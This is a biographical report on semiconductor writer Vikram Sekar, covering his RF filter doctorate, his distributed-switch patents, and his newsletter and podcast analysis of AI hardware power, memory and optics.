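# Vikram Sekar: from radio-frequency chip engineer to semiconductor writer

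## Engineering training and work on radio-frequency chips

Vikram Sekar is a US-based electrical engineer and semiconductor writer. He trained as a designer of microwave filters and then worked on radio switches, the small circuits that control which part of a phone is connected to the antenna. His author line in Reletter's directory entry for his Substack publication, *Vik's Newsletter*, reads "EE PhD. 15+ years in semiconductor engineering." The newsletter began as a set of engineering explainers, and he now uses it to sell research to professionals and investors. It covers the optical links, memory, power supply and chip packaging used in AI hardware. He also hosts the podcast *Semi Doped* with Austin Lyons, an analyst who writes the newsletter *Chipstrat*, and they were still recording it in November 2026.

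### A radio signal's path through a phone

Radio frequency (RF) engineering is the design of circuits that send, receive, filter and switch radio signals. A phone's antenna picks up many transmissions at once, at frequencies from several hundred megahertz (millions of cycles per second) to several gigahertz (billions), and the one it needs may be very faint. The signal goes from the antenna to an RF switch, which connects the antenna to one of several radio paths. Phones need these switches because networks use many frequency bands and a phone has room for only a few antennas. A filter then passes the chosen band and rejects its neighbors, and an amplifier makes the remaining signal strong enough for the rest of the receiver to use. When the phone transmits, the signal follows the reverse path, from a power amplifier to the antenna.

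The patent *Mobile device front end architecture for antenna plexing for multiple frequency bands* (2023) describes a typical arrangement. One filter passes two adjacent bands and the gap between them, another passes only one of those bands, and switches send the antenna's signal through whichever filter the phone needs.

Every part on this route weakens the signal. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a loss of 1 dB is about a fifth of the power and a loss of 3 dB is half. Amplification can't undo loss on the way in, because the amplifier adds its own noise and boosts the existing noise along with the weakened signal. On the way out, the power amplifier has to produce more power to make up for the loss. This drains the battery, and the lost power turns into heat inside a chip a few millimeters across. The heat raises the resistance of the metal and the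 transistors, which adds more loss.

Unwanted coupling occurs because any two conductors that lie close together form a capacitor, which passes more current the faster the voltage alternates. A gigahertz signal therefore crosses gaps that would stop an audio-frequency signal. A phone's own transmission, which is far stronger than any signal the phone receives, can leak through an open switch and swamp the receiver. Isolation is a measure of how well an open switch blocks this leakage.

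Microwave Journal's *Overview of RF Switch Technology and Applications* divides solid-state switches into diodes and field-effect transistors (FETs). The PIN diode, the usual type of diode switch, handles high power and switches quickly, but it needs a steady current to stay on, which is a serious drawback in battery-powered devices. In a FET, a voltage on the gate terminal opens or closes a channel between two other terminals, the source and the drain. Sekar's switch patents all concern FETs.

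In a newsletter post of August 5, 2025, Sekar recalled choosing radio-frequency (RF) design while most of his peers chose digital design, which works with ones and zeros. A digital designer can mostly treat a transistor as a switch that is either open or closed, leaving some margin for its imperfections. In RF design, those imperfections determine how much of the signal is preserved.

### The doctorate

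Sekar took his doctorate at Texas A&M University with a dissertation titled *Advances in Filter Miniaturization and Design/Analysis of RF MEMS Tunable Filters*. The library catalogue lists its year of publication as 2012, but the university's identifier for it is dated August 2011. The catalogue also lists Kamran Entesari as the other contributor, where a supervisor's name normally appears. Entesari co-wrote Sekar's main papers on the subject and, according to *Kamran Entesari*, a profile by the professional society IEEE MTT-S, joined the Texas A&M faculty in 2006.

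Sekar started from the observation that filters are among the bulkiest parts of a wireless system. They are large because they work by resonance, and a resonator's dimensions scale with the wavelength, which is about 21 centimeters in air at 1.4 GHz. Engineers can save room by making the resonator smaller or by building a single filter with a movable pass band to replace several fixed ones.

*A 1.2–1.6-GHz Substrate-Integrated-Waveguide RF MEMS Tunable Filter* (Sekar, Entesari and Armendariz, 2011) describes a filter that can be tuned between 1.2 and 1.6 GHz. A waveguide is a metal enclosure that carries radio waves with little loss. The substrate-integrated kind is built into a circuit board, with copper above and below and rows of metal-plated holes for side walls. The filter is tuned with microelectromechanical (MEMS) switches, which have tiny moving parts that physically open or close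 a circuit. Marcelino Armendariz's thesis, *Tunable Substrate Integrated Waveguide Filters* (2012), explains that metal posts inside the cavity disturb the field, and switching them changes the cavity's resonant frequency.

The 2011 filter covered 1.2 to 1.6 GHz and lost between 2.2 and 4.1 dB depending on the setting, so about 39% to 60% of the power got through. Its quality factor, which compares the energy a resonator stores with the energy it loses in each cycle, ranged from 93 to 132. Sekar and his co-authors described this as the best result reported for off-the-shelf MEMS switches on ordinary circuit board. They also added low-pass filters at both ends, which suppressed signals above the band by at least 28 dB up to 4 GHz but increased the loss by 0.7 to 1.0 dB.

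A year later, Sekar and Entesari (2012) described a smaller version in *A Half-Mode Substrate-Integrated-Waveguide Tunable Filter Using Packaged RF MEMS Switches*. They built it from half a waveguide, cut along its line of symmetry. It tuned over a similar range and lost less of the signal, 1.2 to 3.4 dB. Some of that improvement probably came from its wider passband, about 85 MHz compared with some 50 MHz for the older filter, because a wider filter loses less for the same quality of resonator. The new filter also reflected more of the incoming power, up to 8% compared with at most about 3% for the earlier design.

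### Peregrine and Qualcomm

Sekar had left for industry by the time the half-mode paper appeared in July 2012. The paper lists his address as the RF Modeling Technology Group of Peregrine Semiconductor in San Diego. Modeling at a chip company means measuring transistors and other structures and writing the equations that circuit designers use to simulate their work. The matching company, city and specialty also establish that Entesari's co-author is the Sekar who holds the Peregrine patents.

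Trea's patent database entry *Vikram Sekar* lists six patents from those years. Patent Leaderboard's *Vikram Sekar* lists another from the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, also with a San Diego inventor.

| US patent | Granted | Holder | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,667,217 | May 30, 2017 | Peregrine | Tunable impedance-matching network |
| 9,685,946 | June 20, 2017 | Peregrine | Distributed switches |
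| 9,831,869 | November 28, 2017 | Peregrine | Distributed switches |
| 9,900,004 | February 20, 2018 | Peregrine | Distributed switches |
| 10,148,265 | December 4, 2018 | pSemi (Peregrine's later name) | Distributed switches |
| 10,637,526 | April 28, 2020 | pSemi | Distributed switches |
| 12,224,286 | February 11, 2025 | Qualcomm | Symmetric dual-sided transistor layout |

The count of seven patents slightly overstates Sekar's output, because five belong to one family that goes back to an application of January 2015. Companies often file such follow-ups to claim further aspects of the same invention. The dates also do not show how long Sekar stayed at Peregrine, since an inventor's name remains on later patents in a family even after the inventor leaves the company.

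In a December 2025 copy of his Bluesky profile, Sekar described himself as a senior staff engineer at Qualcomm. It is unclear from the sources whether he still works there. The hosts' page of Semi Doped gives a full career history for Lyons but only a name for Sekar.

The evidence strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the newsletter's author and the Peregrine engineer are the same man. Sekar does not name Texas A&M or Peregrine in any of his public profiles consulted here, but the name, doctorate and field match, and counting back fifteen years from 2026 gives 2011, the date on the dissertation. The Qualcomm patent is weaker evidence than it looks, because a library record of its Chinese version, *Symmetrical double-sided MOS IC*, lists an inventor named Vaithilingam Sekar. The Bluesky profile is separate evidence of the Qualcomm job.

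### Distributed switches

The problem behind the Peregrine family is easiest to see in the simplest kind of RF switch, which connects one common port to either of two others. *Radio frequency switching circuit with distributed switches* (Lu, Bacon and colleagues, 2018), a patent on which Sekar is one of four inventors, starts with this switch. Each of the two paths has a series transistor, in line with the signal, and a shunt transistor, which connects the path to ground. To select path A, the control circuit turns A's series transistor on and its shunt transistor off. On path B, it turns the series transistor off and the shunt transistor on, so any signal that leaks through the series transistor drains to ground before it reaches the port.

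The trouble comes from A's shunt transistor. It is off, but it is still attached to the line, and a FET that is off behaves as a capacitor. As the frequency rises, more and more of the signal escapes through it. The frequency at which half the power is lost follows the proportion

f ∝ 1 / [R × (C_off + C_shunt)]

where R is the resistance at the ports, 50 ohms by convention, C_off is the capacitance of the open series transistor on the unused path, and C_shunt is that of the shunt transistor on the path in use. Lu and colleagues put the usual limit for silicon at the time below 13 GHz. Shrinking the shunt transistor would raise the limit, but a small transistor has a higher resistance when it is on, and so isolates the unused path less well.

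Their way out is to break the shunt transistor into several small ones and space them along a transmission line. Every cable or chip trace has some inductance along its length and some capacitance to ground, and signals travel down it happily because the two balance. The ratio sets the line's impedance:

Z = √(L / C)

The small transistors add to the line's capacitance, C. If the designer adds inductance in proportion, or reduces the line's own capacitance to compensate, the impedance, Z, stays at 50 ohms. The signal then passes the transistors as if they were part of the line, up to a cutoff frequency that depends on how finely the designer has divided the capacitance.

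Lu and colleagues work an example with six sections, a 50-ohm line and a cutoff of 60 GHz. The largest total shunt capacitance that the design can carry is

C_shunt = n / (2π × Z × f_c)

with n the number of sections and f_c the cutoff. The result is 318 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), or 53 per section. Put all 318 in one place and at 10 GHz they would offer the signal a 50-ohm route to ground, as inviting as the load it is supposed to reach. With a single section, the formula would permit only 53 femtofarads in all. Six sections thus allow six times as much shunt transistor for the same cutoff.

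In simulations that held the total capacitance and line length constant, the frequency at which the switch had lost 1.5 dB rose from 21.5 GHz with four sections to 25.4 GHz with five and 29.9 GHz with six. A 1.5 dB loss is a stricter limit than the half-power point used for the 13 GHz figure, so the improvement over an ordinary switch is larger than the difference between these frequencies. A manufactured chip would have stray effects that a simulation can miss. Adding sections also improves isolation, because each section on the unused path adds a filter stage between the leakage and the port.

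Dividing the transistors increases the area needed for resistors. Each FET needs a resistor at its gate, and a transistor one-sixth the size needs a resistor six times as large to behave the same way at low frequencies. The problem is worse in high-power switches, which stack several transistors in series so that none bears the full voltage. With six sections of four stacked transistors, the resistors would take up 24 times the area they need in an undivided design. Lu and colleagues split each resistor into a small part beside the gate and a large part, shared among many transistors, farther away where there is room. Every independent claim of the 2018 patent requires this split resistor, so the patent's legal protection is narrower than its title implies.

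Lu and colleagues also place shunt transistors on both sides of the line. This evens out the electromagnetic field, gives the current more routes to ground, and spreads out the parts that generate heat.

The Qualcomm patent addresses the same stray capacitance within the transistor itself. It describes a chip with wiring on both faces. Moving the drain's connection to the back, away from the source's connection on the front, lowers the transistor's capacitance when it is off, which reduces leakage. But the gate then has more capacitance to one side of the transistor than to the other, and this imbalance distorts the signal, producing energy at twice its frequency. A transmission at 900 MHz would then put some power at 1.8 GHz, which another service may be using. The remedy is to divide the transistor into neighboring sections and alternate their connections, with the source in front and the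 drain behind in one section and the reverse in the next, so that the imbalances largely cancel.

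## The newsletter: from engineering explainers to paid research on AI hardware

In mid-2025 Sekar was writing mainly for people who worked in the chip industry or hoped to. In a post from that period, *Why the Future of RF Amplification in Satellites is Solid-State Devices on GaN*, he described Vik's Newsletter as a weekly publication about learning chip design, keeping up with complex topics and building a career in chips. By spring 2026 he was describing the newsletter on Reletter as "AI infrastructure research" for "professionals and investors".

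It is unclear when or why Sekar started the newsletter, or when he began charging for it. The issue count gives only a rough idea of its age, because he has changed his schedule at least once. Reletter counted 158 issues in spring 2026, which would take about a year and a half at two a week, or three years at one a week.

### What he wrote about in 2025

The satellite post was close to his own training. A satellite must send its signal hundreds or thousands of kilometers on limited solar power, so its amplifier needs to be efficient. Satellite builders have long used traveling-wave tubes, vacuum devices in which a beam of electrons transfers energy to a radio wave. Sekar's title favors solid-state amplifiers built with gallium nitride (GaN) transistors. GaN is a semiconductor that handles higher voltages and powers than silicon.

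Other posts dealt with engineers' skills. In *The Decline of MATLAB*, a Vik's Newsletter post from the summer of 2025 subtitled "What Engineers Should Learn Instead", Sekar wrote about MATLAB, a commercial programming environment that engineers use for numerical work such as signal processing. He noted that it had long been the default for anyone learning technical computing, and that readers who had programmed hardware at engineering school or as a hobby had probably used it.

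At the top of the same post, Sekar advertised three pieces that paying subscribers had received in July:

- *Understanding High-Voltage DC Power Architectures for AI Megafactories*
- *Why Building Smarter EDA Tools Is Key To Winning The AI Era*
- *A Detailed Playbook to Leveling Up Your Meetings, Mentorship, and Career Conversations*

EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design and check chips. Two of the three pieces were already about AI, well before Sekar described the whole newsletter that way. The third would be of little use to an investor. Three titles are a small sample, and Sekar picked them to attract subscribers, but they show that he was selling career advice alongside technical analysis.

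His slogan changed more slowly than his subjects. In the summer of 2025 it was "Understand the semiconductor industry. Stay ahead of the curve." In late 2025 *Zephyr's Substack*, another technology newsletter, still showed a slightly shorter version in its recommendations. Neither version mentioned AI or investors.

The recent issues listed on Reletter in spring 2026 had moved further toward business. *Tokenmaxxing and the Token Value Chain*, a paid piece, covered who profits from heavy use of AI models and who pays for it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and AI companies often charge by the token. Sekar still wrote about engineering. *MicroLEDs vs. Lasers: The Linewidth Tradeoff* discussed the physics of linewidth, the spread of wavelengths in a light source, but it started from a product debate, with talk about the lasers of Lumentum, an optical-components company,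 and doubts about whether tiny light-emitting diodes could work in data centers.

### Free and paid issues

In 2025 Sekar used short free posts to attract readers and longer ones to earn money. The free weekday edition offered a small idea, tip or insight that took less than five minutes to read. On some Sundays he also made a full deep dive free, such as the satellite post, and noted that paying subscribers received articles like it along with a growing library of resources and past issues.

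He offered discounts to students and lower prices to readers in countries with less purchasing power. He also suggested that readers charge the subscription to their employer and forward the email to their manager. He evidently aimed the subscription at students and working engineers, some with a training budget.

The 2026 schedule looks different. Reletter describes the newsletter as a twice-weekly mix of free and paid issues. The four issues it lists alternate between longer articles and TWiC, the regular news round-up, and the two round-ups are a week apart. Only the tokenmaxxing article is labelled "Paid", so the microLED article and both round-ups were apparently free.

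The free round-ups cover share prices as well as technology. One opened with Intel's market value passing $300 billion, about three times its level six to nine months earlier. Sekar linked Intel's better prospects to EMIB, its method of joining several chips in one package, at a time when TSMC's competing CoWoS packaging was in short supply. Another round-up promoted that week's longer article on why demand for memory chips would hold up.

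Sekar's subscription price does not appear in the sources. The newsletter directory SideStack lists *Chipstrat*, written by his podcast co-host Lyons, at $50 a month or $500 a year. That is the nearest comparison, since both men write about chips for technology professionals and investors, but it doesn't show what Sekar charged students and engineers in 2025.

### Readership

According to the same SideStack entry, from mid-2026, Vik's Newsletter had more than 16,000 free subscribers. That was more than *Chipstrat* (over 10,000) and Ian Cutress's semiconductor newsletter, *More Than Moore* (over 12,000), but fewer than *The Chip Letter* (over 27,000), which covers computer history and architecture.

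The number of paying subscribers is much harder to determine. SideStack lists "100+", but it gives the same figure for all six newsletters on the page, so this must be a minimum. A hundred paying readers would be about 0.6% of Sekar's free list, but the real share could be several times higher.

Reletter also ranks the newsletter 19th in a Substack chart but doesn't name the chart. Substack has separate charts for different subjects, and 19th place would mean much less in a narrow category than in a broad one.

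Some of Sekar's readers come from outside the chip industry. In January 2026, Vik's Newsletter was one of the 15 recommendations on Venkatesh Rao's *Contraptions*, a newsletter about ideas "from philosophy to technology". Substack shows a publication's recommendations to its readers, which can bring the recommended newsletters new subscribers. Lyons also recommends Vik's Newsletter on *Chipstrat*, though as Sekar's podcast partner he has an interest in its success.

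### Writing for investors while working in the industry

Sekar still described himself as a Qualcomm engineer in December 2025, a few months before the newsletter's pitch to investors appeared on Reletter. He and Lyons appeal to investors more directly on their podcast, which they advertise as "Alpha for engineers and investors alike". Alpha is an investing term for returns above the market's.

An engineer at a chip company may know about unannounced products, suppliers' problems or customers' orders. Employers normally forbid staff to disclose such things, and US securities law restricts trading on important nonpublic information or tipping off others who might trade on it. A writer can work entirely from public sources, but readers can't easily check that he has. He also has a conflict of interest when he assesses his employer's competitors. Qualcomm announced AI processors for data centers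 in October 2025, which brought its business closer to the newsletter's subject.

None of this is evidence that Sekar has misused information. He now writes mostly about topics outside the radio work in his patents, so he is less likely to be drawing on confidential knowledge from that work. It also means that his engineering experience applies less directly to what he writes. His author line on Reletter includes "I've helped build the technology I write about." His patents support this for radio chips, but they do not show that he has worked on optical links, memory or data-center power.

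Other engineers who write about chips address the problem openly. Posts in the free newsletter *Chip Insights* open with a disclaimer, visible in its Reletter entry, that the opinions are personal, do not reflect the views of any employer and are not investment advice. Sekar's author line on Reletter and his introductions to the MATLAB and satellite posts include no such disclaimer and name no employer. It is unclear whether he publishes a disclaimer elsewhere or owns shares in the companies he covers. A disclaimer like the one in *Chip Insights* would not show whether he owns shares, because it does not mention the writer's own investments.

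## How he reasons from physics to companies

When Sekar assesses a chip company, he tends to start with a physical limit. He works out which component the limit will force engineers to change, then looks at who sells the replacement. His fullest example is the electricity supply of AI racks, which he wrote about in a newsletter post in spring 2026 and explained in the May 8 podcast episode, *Power as the Next Physics Wall for AI*. Lyons mostly asked questions in that episode, so the argument is Sekar's own. For several other topics, the evidence is episode notes written for both hosts, so this report treats the views in them as shared.

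### Power at 800 volts

Sekar said that a rack, a cabinet of servers, drew 10 to 20 kilowatts before AI and that a current AI rack draws 100 to 120. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, plans a rack called Kyber for 2027. Sekar expects it to draw 600 kilowatts and one-megawatt racks to follow.

Power is voltage times current, so the choice of voltage settles the current:

I = P / V

At 48 volts, the usual supply in Sekar's account, a 600-kilowatt rack draws 12,500 amperes. At 800 volts it draws 750. The heat lost in a conductor depends on the square of the current:

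P_heat = I² × R

The current at 800 volts is 16.7 times lower than at 48 volts, so the same conductor gives off about 278 times less heat. Sekar estimated on air that the heat would fall 100 to 200 times, which understates his case. If the copper bars that carry power through the rack had a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm, they would give off 15.6 kilowatts at 48 volts, about as much as an entire older rack consumes, and 56 watts at 800 volts.

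With so little current, engineers would instead use bars with much less copper and accept somewhat more heat, so part of the benefit is lighter and cheaper wiring. Nvidia estimates that a one-megawatt rack on the old system would need up to 200 kilograms of copper bar.

Nvidia starts from 54 volts instead of 48. At 54 volts, a 600-kilowatt rack draws about 11,100 amperes, and moving to 800 volts cuts the heat about 219-fold. The difference does not affect Sekar's conclusion.

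Nvidia, which wants customers to adopt the design, forecasts a much smaller gain for the whole power system, up to 5% in efficiency. The two figures are compatible because wiring inside the rack accounts for only a small part of the loss. In the example above, the bars waste 2.6% of the rack's power, so eliminating that loss could save no more than that. Nvidia expects further savings from converting grid power to 800 volts direct current once, at the edge of the data center, which removes several later conversions.

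Nvidia also cites a lack of space. At 54 volts, the power supplies for a megawatt-scale Kyber rack would take up 64 units of rack height, which is more than a standard rack has, and leave no room for processors.

Raising the rack voltage does not eliminate high currents, because the processors run at about one volt or less. If all 600 kilowatts reached the chips at 0.8 volts, the currents would add up to 750,000 amperes. Engineers can at best keep the high-current part of the path short, so Sekar favors vertical power delivery, which puts the last converter directly beneath the processor. He compares it to co-packaged optics (CPO), in which optical links sit in the same package as a processor or switch chip so that the signal travels as light for as much of its route as possible.

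Intel (2026) supports the general diagnosis in a white paper from its contract-manufacturing business. Intel describes power delivery as a significant limit on data-center chips and warns that stacking chips makes the problem worse by concentrating the current. It sells power-delivery technology, so it too has an interest in people taking the problem seriously.

### From the voltage to the suppliers

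A rack fed at 800 volts needs a converter that data centers did not previously use. Sekar calls this a new "socket", the industry's word for a place in a design that suppliers compete to fill. The converter's transistors must withstand high voltages. Electric cars already use 800-volt systems, and their suppliers make suitable parts from silicon, silicon carbide (SiC) and gallium nitride (GaN). Sekar argues that data centers might as well use these parts, which are built to survive heat and rough conditions. Chipmakers that depend on the car market would gain new customers.

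In *Feeding the Leviathan*, the investment firm Intel Capital expects SiC to dominate closer to the grid and GaN to suit the final stages near the processor, although cost is still a barrier to both of these newer materials.

Nvidia names ten chip companies as partners in its 800-volt program, including Infineon, Navitas, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments. This fits Sekar's view that power is a "wide open problem", unlike the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside an AI processor, which only three companies make. It also makes the investor's job harder, because the electrical argument is good evidence that racks will need the converter, but not of which of the ten companies will win the orders or how profitable those orders will be.

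The new socket may not be the biggest market either. Power passes through several stages on its way to a chip, and Sekar describes today's chain roughly as follows:

| Stage | Approximate voltage after it |
|---|---|
| Campus substation | 10,000–30,000 |
| Utility room | 400–430 |
| Power supply in the rack | 48 |
| Intermediate converter | 12 or 6 |
| Voltage regulator beside the processor | 1 or less |

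The regulators in the last row have to hold the voltage very precisely, and a data center needs more of them than of any other converter. Sekar sees them as the mass market.

The industry has not settled how to get from 800 volts to the regulators. One option is to step down to 48 volts and keep the equipment that already runs on it. Texas Instruments and Navitas are among the companies pushing to convert directly to about 6 volts. Skipping a stage saves power, because two stages that are each 98% efficient together deliver only 96% of it. But the single converter then has to reduce the voltage 133-fold instead of 17-fold. At 6 volts the rack's current would also be 100,000 amperes, so the converter would have to sit very close to the processors. Suppliers of 48-volt parts would lose business if customers converted directly. Sekar did not predict which approach would win.

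He also told listeners that people who followed data-center power already knew this. Nvidia had exhibited an 800-volt design at its 2025 conference, a year before the episode. Sekar's contribution was to connect the physics to the supply chain in terms an investor could follow. Nvidia acknowledges that safety, technical standards, staff training and fault detection need work, and any of these could delay the suppliers' sales even if the electrical argument is right.

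### Memory costs and stacked flash

In September 2025 Sekar put HBM at 50% to 60% of the cost of a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI work. The sources contain no independent cost breakdown to check this against. The figure is plausible only as a share of manufacturing cost. Nvidia sells GPUs for several times what they cost to make, so HBM must be a much smaller share of the sale price.

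If he was right, a doubling of HBM prices would raise the cost of making a GPU by 50% to 60% without adding any computing power. Sekar and Lyons made a similar point about memory in general in the May 2026 episode. A viewer had objected that companies ought to spend more on memory because it was the real bottleneck. Sekar answered that the extra spending was mostly due to inflation and did nothing to move data faster. Lyons compared it to paying $2.50 for a gallon of milk that used to cost $2. Their answer holds when a buyer pays more for the same chips, but buying more memory does relieve the bottleneck.

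Sekar also suggested in September 2025 that flash, the storage used in phones and solid-state drives, might become a new tier of memory for AI. Flash holds much more than HBM for the same price, but it responds more slowly and wears out with repeated writing. The flash maker Sandisk had already proposed a faster version, high-bandwidth flash (HBF). According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Flash Getting Stacked High-Bandwidth Version*, HBF stacks 16 flash chips on a base chip and fits the same footprint as HBM. It is aimed at inference, the running of a trained model. Inference suits flash because it constantly reads the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, but seldom rewrites them.

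Sandisk and the memory maker SK hynix moved the idea closer to a product on August 4, 2026, when they published the first HBF specification, according to tbreak's *Sandisk says flash, not HBM, can fix AI's memory crunch*. NAND Research's *High Bandwidth Flash* (2026) gives a capacity of up to 512 gigabytes per package and speeds from about 0.4 to 3.0 terabytes per second. It places HBF between HBM and solid-state drives, the new tier Sekar had in mind.

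Even at the top speed, reading 512 gigabytes takes about 0.17 seconds. A model that filled the package and used every parameter for each token could therefore make only about six passes a second. However, each pass can serve many users at once, and many models use only some of their parameters at a time. HBF is therefore more likely to supplement HBM than to replace it. Sandisk's *Scaling the Memory Wall* gave targets of the second half of 2026 for first samples and early 2027 for the first inference devices. An industry specification now supports Sekar's forecast, but the forecast still depends on chip designers adopting HBF.

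### Optics against copper

Sekar described the power problem as a repeat of one already seen in data links. A high-frequency electrical signal travels mostly near the surface of a wire, which is called the skin effect. As the frequency rises, less of the copper carries current, so the resistance increases. Sekar calls resistance the fundamental reason that the industry turned from copper to optical links.

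This is a simplification. Resistance from the skin effect grows only with the square root of frequency, so on its own it would shorten a cable's reach by about 29% each time the frequency doubled. The insulation around the wire also absorbs energy, and that loss grows faster. Marvell, a chip company that sells optical components, says in *The Copper Wall and the Rise of Optics* that the combined losses halve the reach whenever the bandwidth doubles. It concludes that copper can no longer connect a whole rack at 400 gigabits per second per lane (400G).

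Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, contradicted this in March 2026. He said 400G per lane worked over copper in Broadcom's laboratories, which could push CPO back to 2030 or later. Lyons and Sekar discussed his claim in *The Great Optics-Copper Crossroads* at the end of a confusing week for investors. Nvidia had just invested $4 billion in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent, while Credo, which makes copper cables, had reported sales growth of 200%. The hosts concluded that data centers would use both copper and optics and that "the real question is timing".

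Broadcom sells CPO, so Tan, its chief executive, seemed to be talking down one of his own products. Sekar had a theory about why. The episode notes label it a "4D chess conspiracy theory", which suggests a hidden strategy and perhaps a joke, but give no details of the strategy.

Tan's earlier statements make a maneuver specific to that week less likely. He had already said in December 2025 that silicon photonics, the technology behind CPO, would not matter in data centers "anytime soon" (Nenni, *Silicon photonics won't matter 'anytime soon' says Broadcom CEO*, 2025). In June he repeated the case for copper, but only for links within a rack, and in the same prepared remarks he claimed industry leadership in CPO and in lasers (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

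Broadcom has products to sell whether or not the market moves to CPO. A week after Tan's March comments, Broadcom (2026) announced a 400G-per-lane chip for pluggable optical modules. These modules plug into the front of a switch, and CPO is meant to replace them, so a delay to CPO would help their sales. Tan may well have been protecting Broadcom's current business, which would be a simple explanation for his comments.

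The evidence since March favors the hosts' shared conclusion. By July, Nvidia was shipping a new CPO switch to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping its own in limited numbers, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. The research firm TrendForce warned in the same report that manufacturing yields and packaging capacity could hold back growth. These early switches mainly connect one rack to another, so they do not refute Tan's claim about links inside a rack.

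A better test is when optics will replace copper in the links that make a group of processors work as one machine. Most of these links still use copper. Nvidia plans to use CPO for them in its Feynman rack, due in 2028, according to a trade article reposted on longform.social. That would be two years earlier than Tan's comments implied. In October, Rakesh Chopra of the network-equipment maker Cisco said the shift was near because these groups of processors were outgrowing a single rack (Anthony, 2026, *AI infrastructure networking moves from copper to optics*).

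Sekar and Lyons had already applied the case for optics to individual companies in an episode of February 27, 2026. They followed the supply chain from AXT, which makes the indium phosphide wafers used for lasers, through Lumentum and Coherent to Corning, which makes the fiber. They asked which companies had lasting advantages and which shares were "priced for perfection". AXT, for example, supplied a critical material, but its shares had already risen steeply despite thin earnings, and it was exposed to Chinese export controls.

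In March, Sekar and his co-host Lyons recalled a cautionary example from the same industry. Shares in Applied Optoelectronics, a maker of optical modules, fell from over $100 to $1.48 after data centers moved to 100-gigabit links. The company had the wrong product, so overall demand for optics did not protect it.

Sekar's engineering knowledge was most useful when the hosts discussed Coherent's results in May. Lyons quoted the company's chief executive, who reported healthy yields from six-inch indium phosphide wafers. These have four times the area of three-inch wafers and cut the cost of each laser by more than half. Sekar asked which lasers the yields referred to. A 50-milliwatt laser is much easier to make than a 400-milliwatt one, and a laser that shines steadily is simpler than one with a built-in modulator, which also encodes data. A company could therefore report good yields on easy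 lasers without revealing much about the valuable ones. Lyons doubted that Coherent would publish that detail and suggested looking for signs of it in revenue and profit margins. Sekar agreed that high yields on expensive lasers would show up there.

### Huawei, export controls and India

In May 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced the "tau scaling law". Tau is the engineering symbol for delay, and Huawei proposes shortening the time signals take to cross a system instead of only shrinking the transistors. One method is to split a circuit into two layers and bond them face to face, so that long wires across the chip can be replaced by short vertical ones. Halving the length of a plain wire halves both its resistance and its capacitance, which cuts its delay to about a quarter.

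Huawei claimed it could match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031 without EUV lithography, according to The Next Web's *Huawei's 'chip queen' returns from seven years in the shadows*. EUV machines pattern chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China, so some commentators took the announcement to mean that the controls had failed.

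In an episode of May 29, Sekar and Lyons rejected the label "EUV killer" and described the plan as rational engineering under constraint. Stacking two layers doubles the transistors in a given area, but the manufacturer has to process two wafers to get them. This requires more use of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which ASML also sells, so the hosts considered the news good for ASML. They also argued that manufacturers with EUV could stack their own, denser layers, which would leave Huawei further behind.

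Futurum's *Does Huawei's Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* supports much of this. Its analysts judged that the chipmakers TSMC and Intel kept a commanding lead in manufacturing processes and were making steady progress in bonding. But they took seriously Huawei's claim to have connections only 1.5 micrometers apart in production. The Next Web listed heat, design software and yield as serious obstacles. Heat is a particular problem because two active layers produce more of it in the same area, and the buried one is harder to cool.

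The hosts' argument about ASML is weaker than their technical argument. Export rules also restrict sales of ASML's more advanced DUV machines to China, so higher demand there may not increase the company's revenue.

They also pointed out that hybrid bonding, the technique that joins the layers, is not controlled the way EUV is. Huawei therefore has a legal route to better chips, even if it costs more and leads to a less advanced product. On this evidence, export controls have slowed Huawei and raised its costs without stopping its progress. Sinolytics' *Semiconductors* likewise traces the tau law partly to the restrictions the United States imposed on the company in 2019, though it also cites the soaring cost, for every chipmaker, of shrinking transistors.

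The hosts had also discussed cost a week earlier, in an episode on lithography, which they called a story of "economics, not physics". They said an EUV machine costs about $400 million and a new factory needs roughly 15. These machines would therefore account for about $6 billion of the factory's total cost of $20 billion to $30 billion.

Sekar has also been cautious about India's 180-nanometer processor. The most advanced factories used 180-nanometer manufacturing around 2000. It can still produce reliable chips for uses where speed matters little, but making such a chip is not evidence that a country can compete in phone or AI processors.

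A search found nothing by Sekar on AI safety or AI regulation beyond his comments on export controls.

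## Semi Doped: the podcast with Austin Lyons

Sekar and Lyons released the first episode of *Semi Doped*, about Nvidia's deal with Groq, on January 5, 2026. Groq is a startup whose chips run AI models with very little delay. The hosts disagreed with people who took the deal to mean that GPUs and HBM were obsolete. Groq's chips keep a model in SRAM, memory built into the processor, which is much faster than HBM but holds far less. The hosts expected such chips to suit small models that need to answer immediately, and the largest models to stay on GPUs.

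Sekar and Lyons have come back to this trade-off several times. When the chip company Cerebras went public in May, they discussed its processor, which takes up an entire silicon wafer but has only 44 gigabytes of SRAM. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes, so it has to be spread over four wafers.

### The hosts and the name

"Semi" is industry shorthand for semiconductor, and doping makes silicon useful by adding atoms of other elements. Pure silicon conducts poorly because nearly all its electrons are tied up in bonds between atoms. A phosphorus atom has one more outer electron than a silicon atom, and the extra electron is free to carry current. Adding one phosphorus atom for every five million silicon atoms raises the number of free electrons about a millionfold. Boron has one fewer outer electron than silicon and leaves a gap, or hole, that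 also carries current. A transistor needs both regions with extra electrons and regions with holes.

The sources don't make clear how the two hosts met. Lyons has some hands-on experience of chip research. The lithography episode includes a chapter on his time in a clean room working with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the March 13 episode, he explained the chips Meta designs for itself, and Sekar examined the laser maker Applied Optoelectronics.

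Each host also uses the show to promote his own newsletter. The March 6 episode on optics and copper opened with about three minutes of newsletter plugs.

The podcast is also the best evidence of a change in Sekar's work. In their published notes for the May 4 episode, he and Lyons titled the first chapter "Intro and Vik goes full-time". This suggests that he had left his engineering job, most likely the one at Qualcomm, to write and record. If so, he spent the podcast's first four months covering the chip industry while working in it. Later in the episode, the hosts discussed a custom chip that Qualcomm was due to ship in December.

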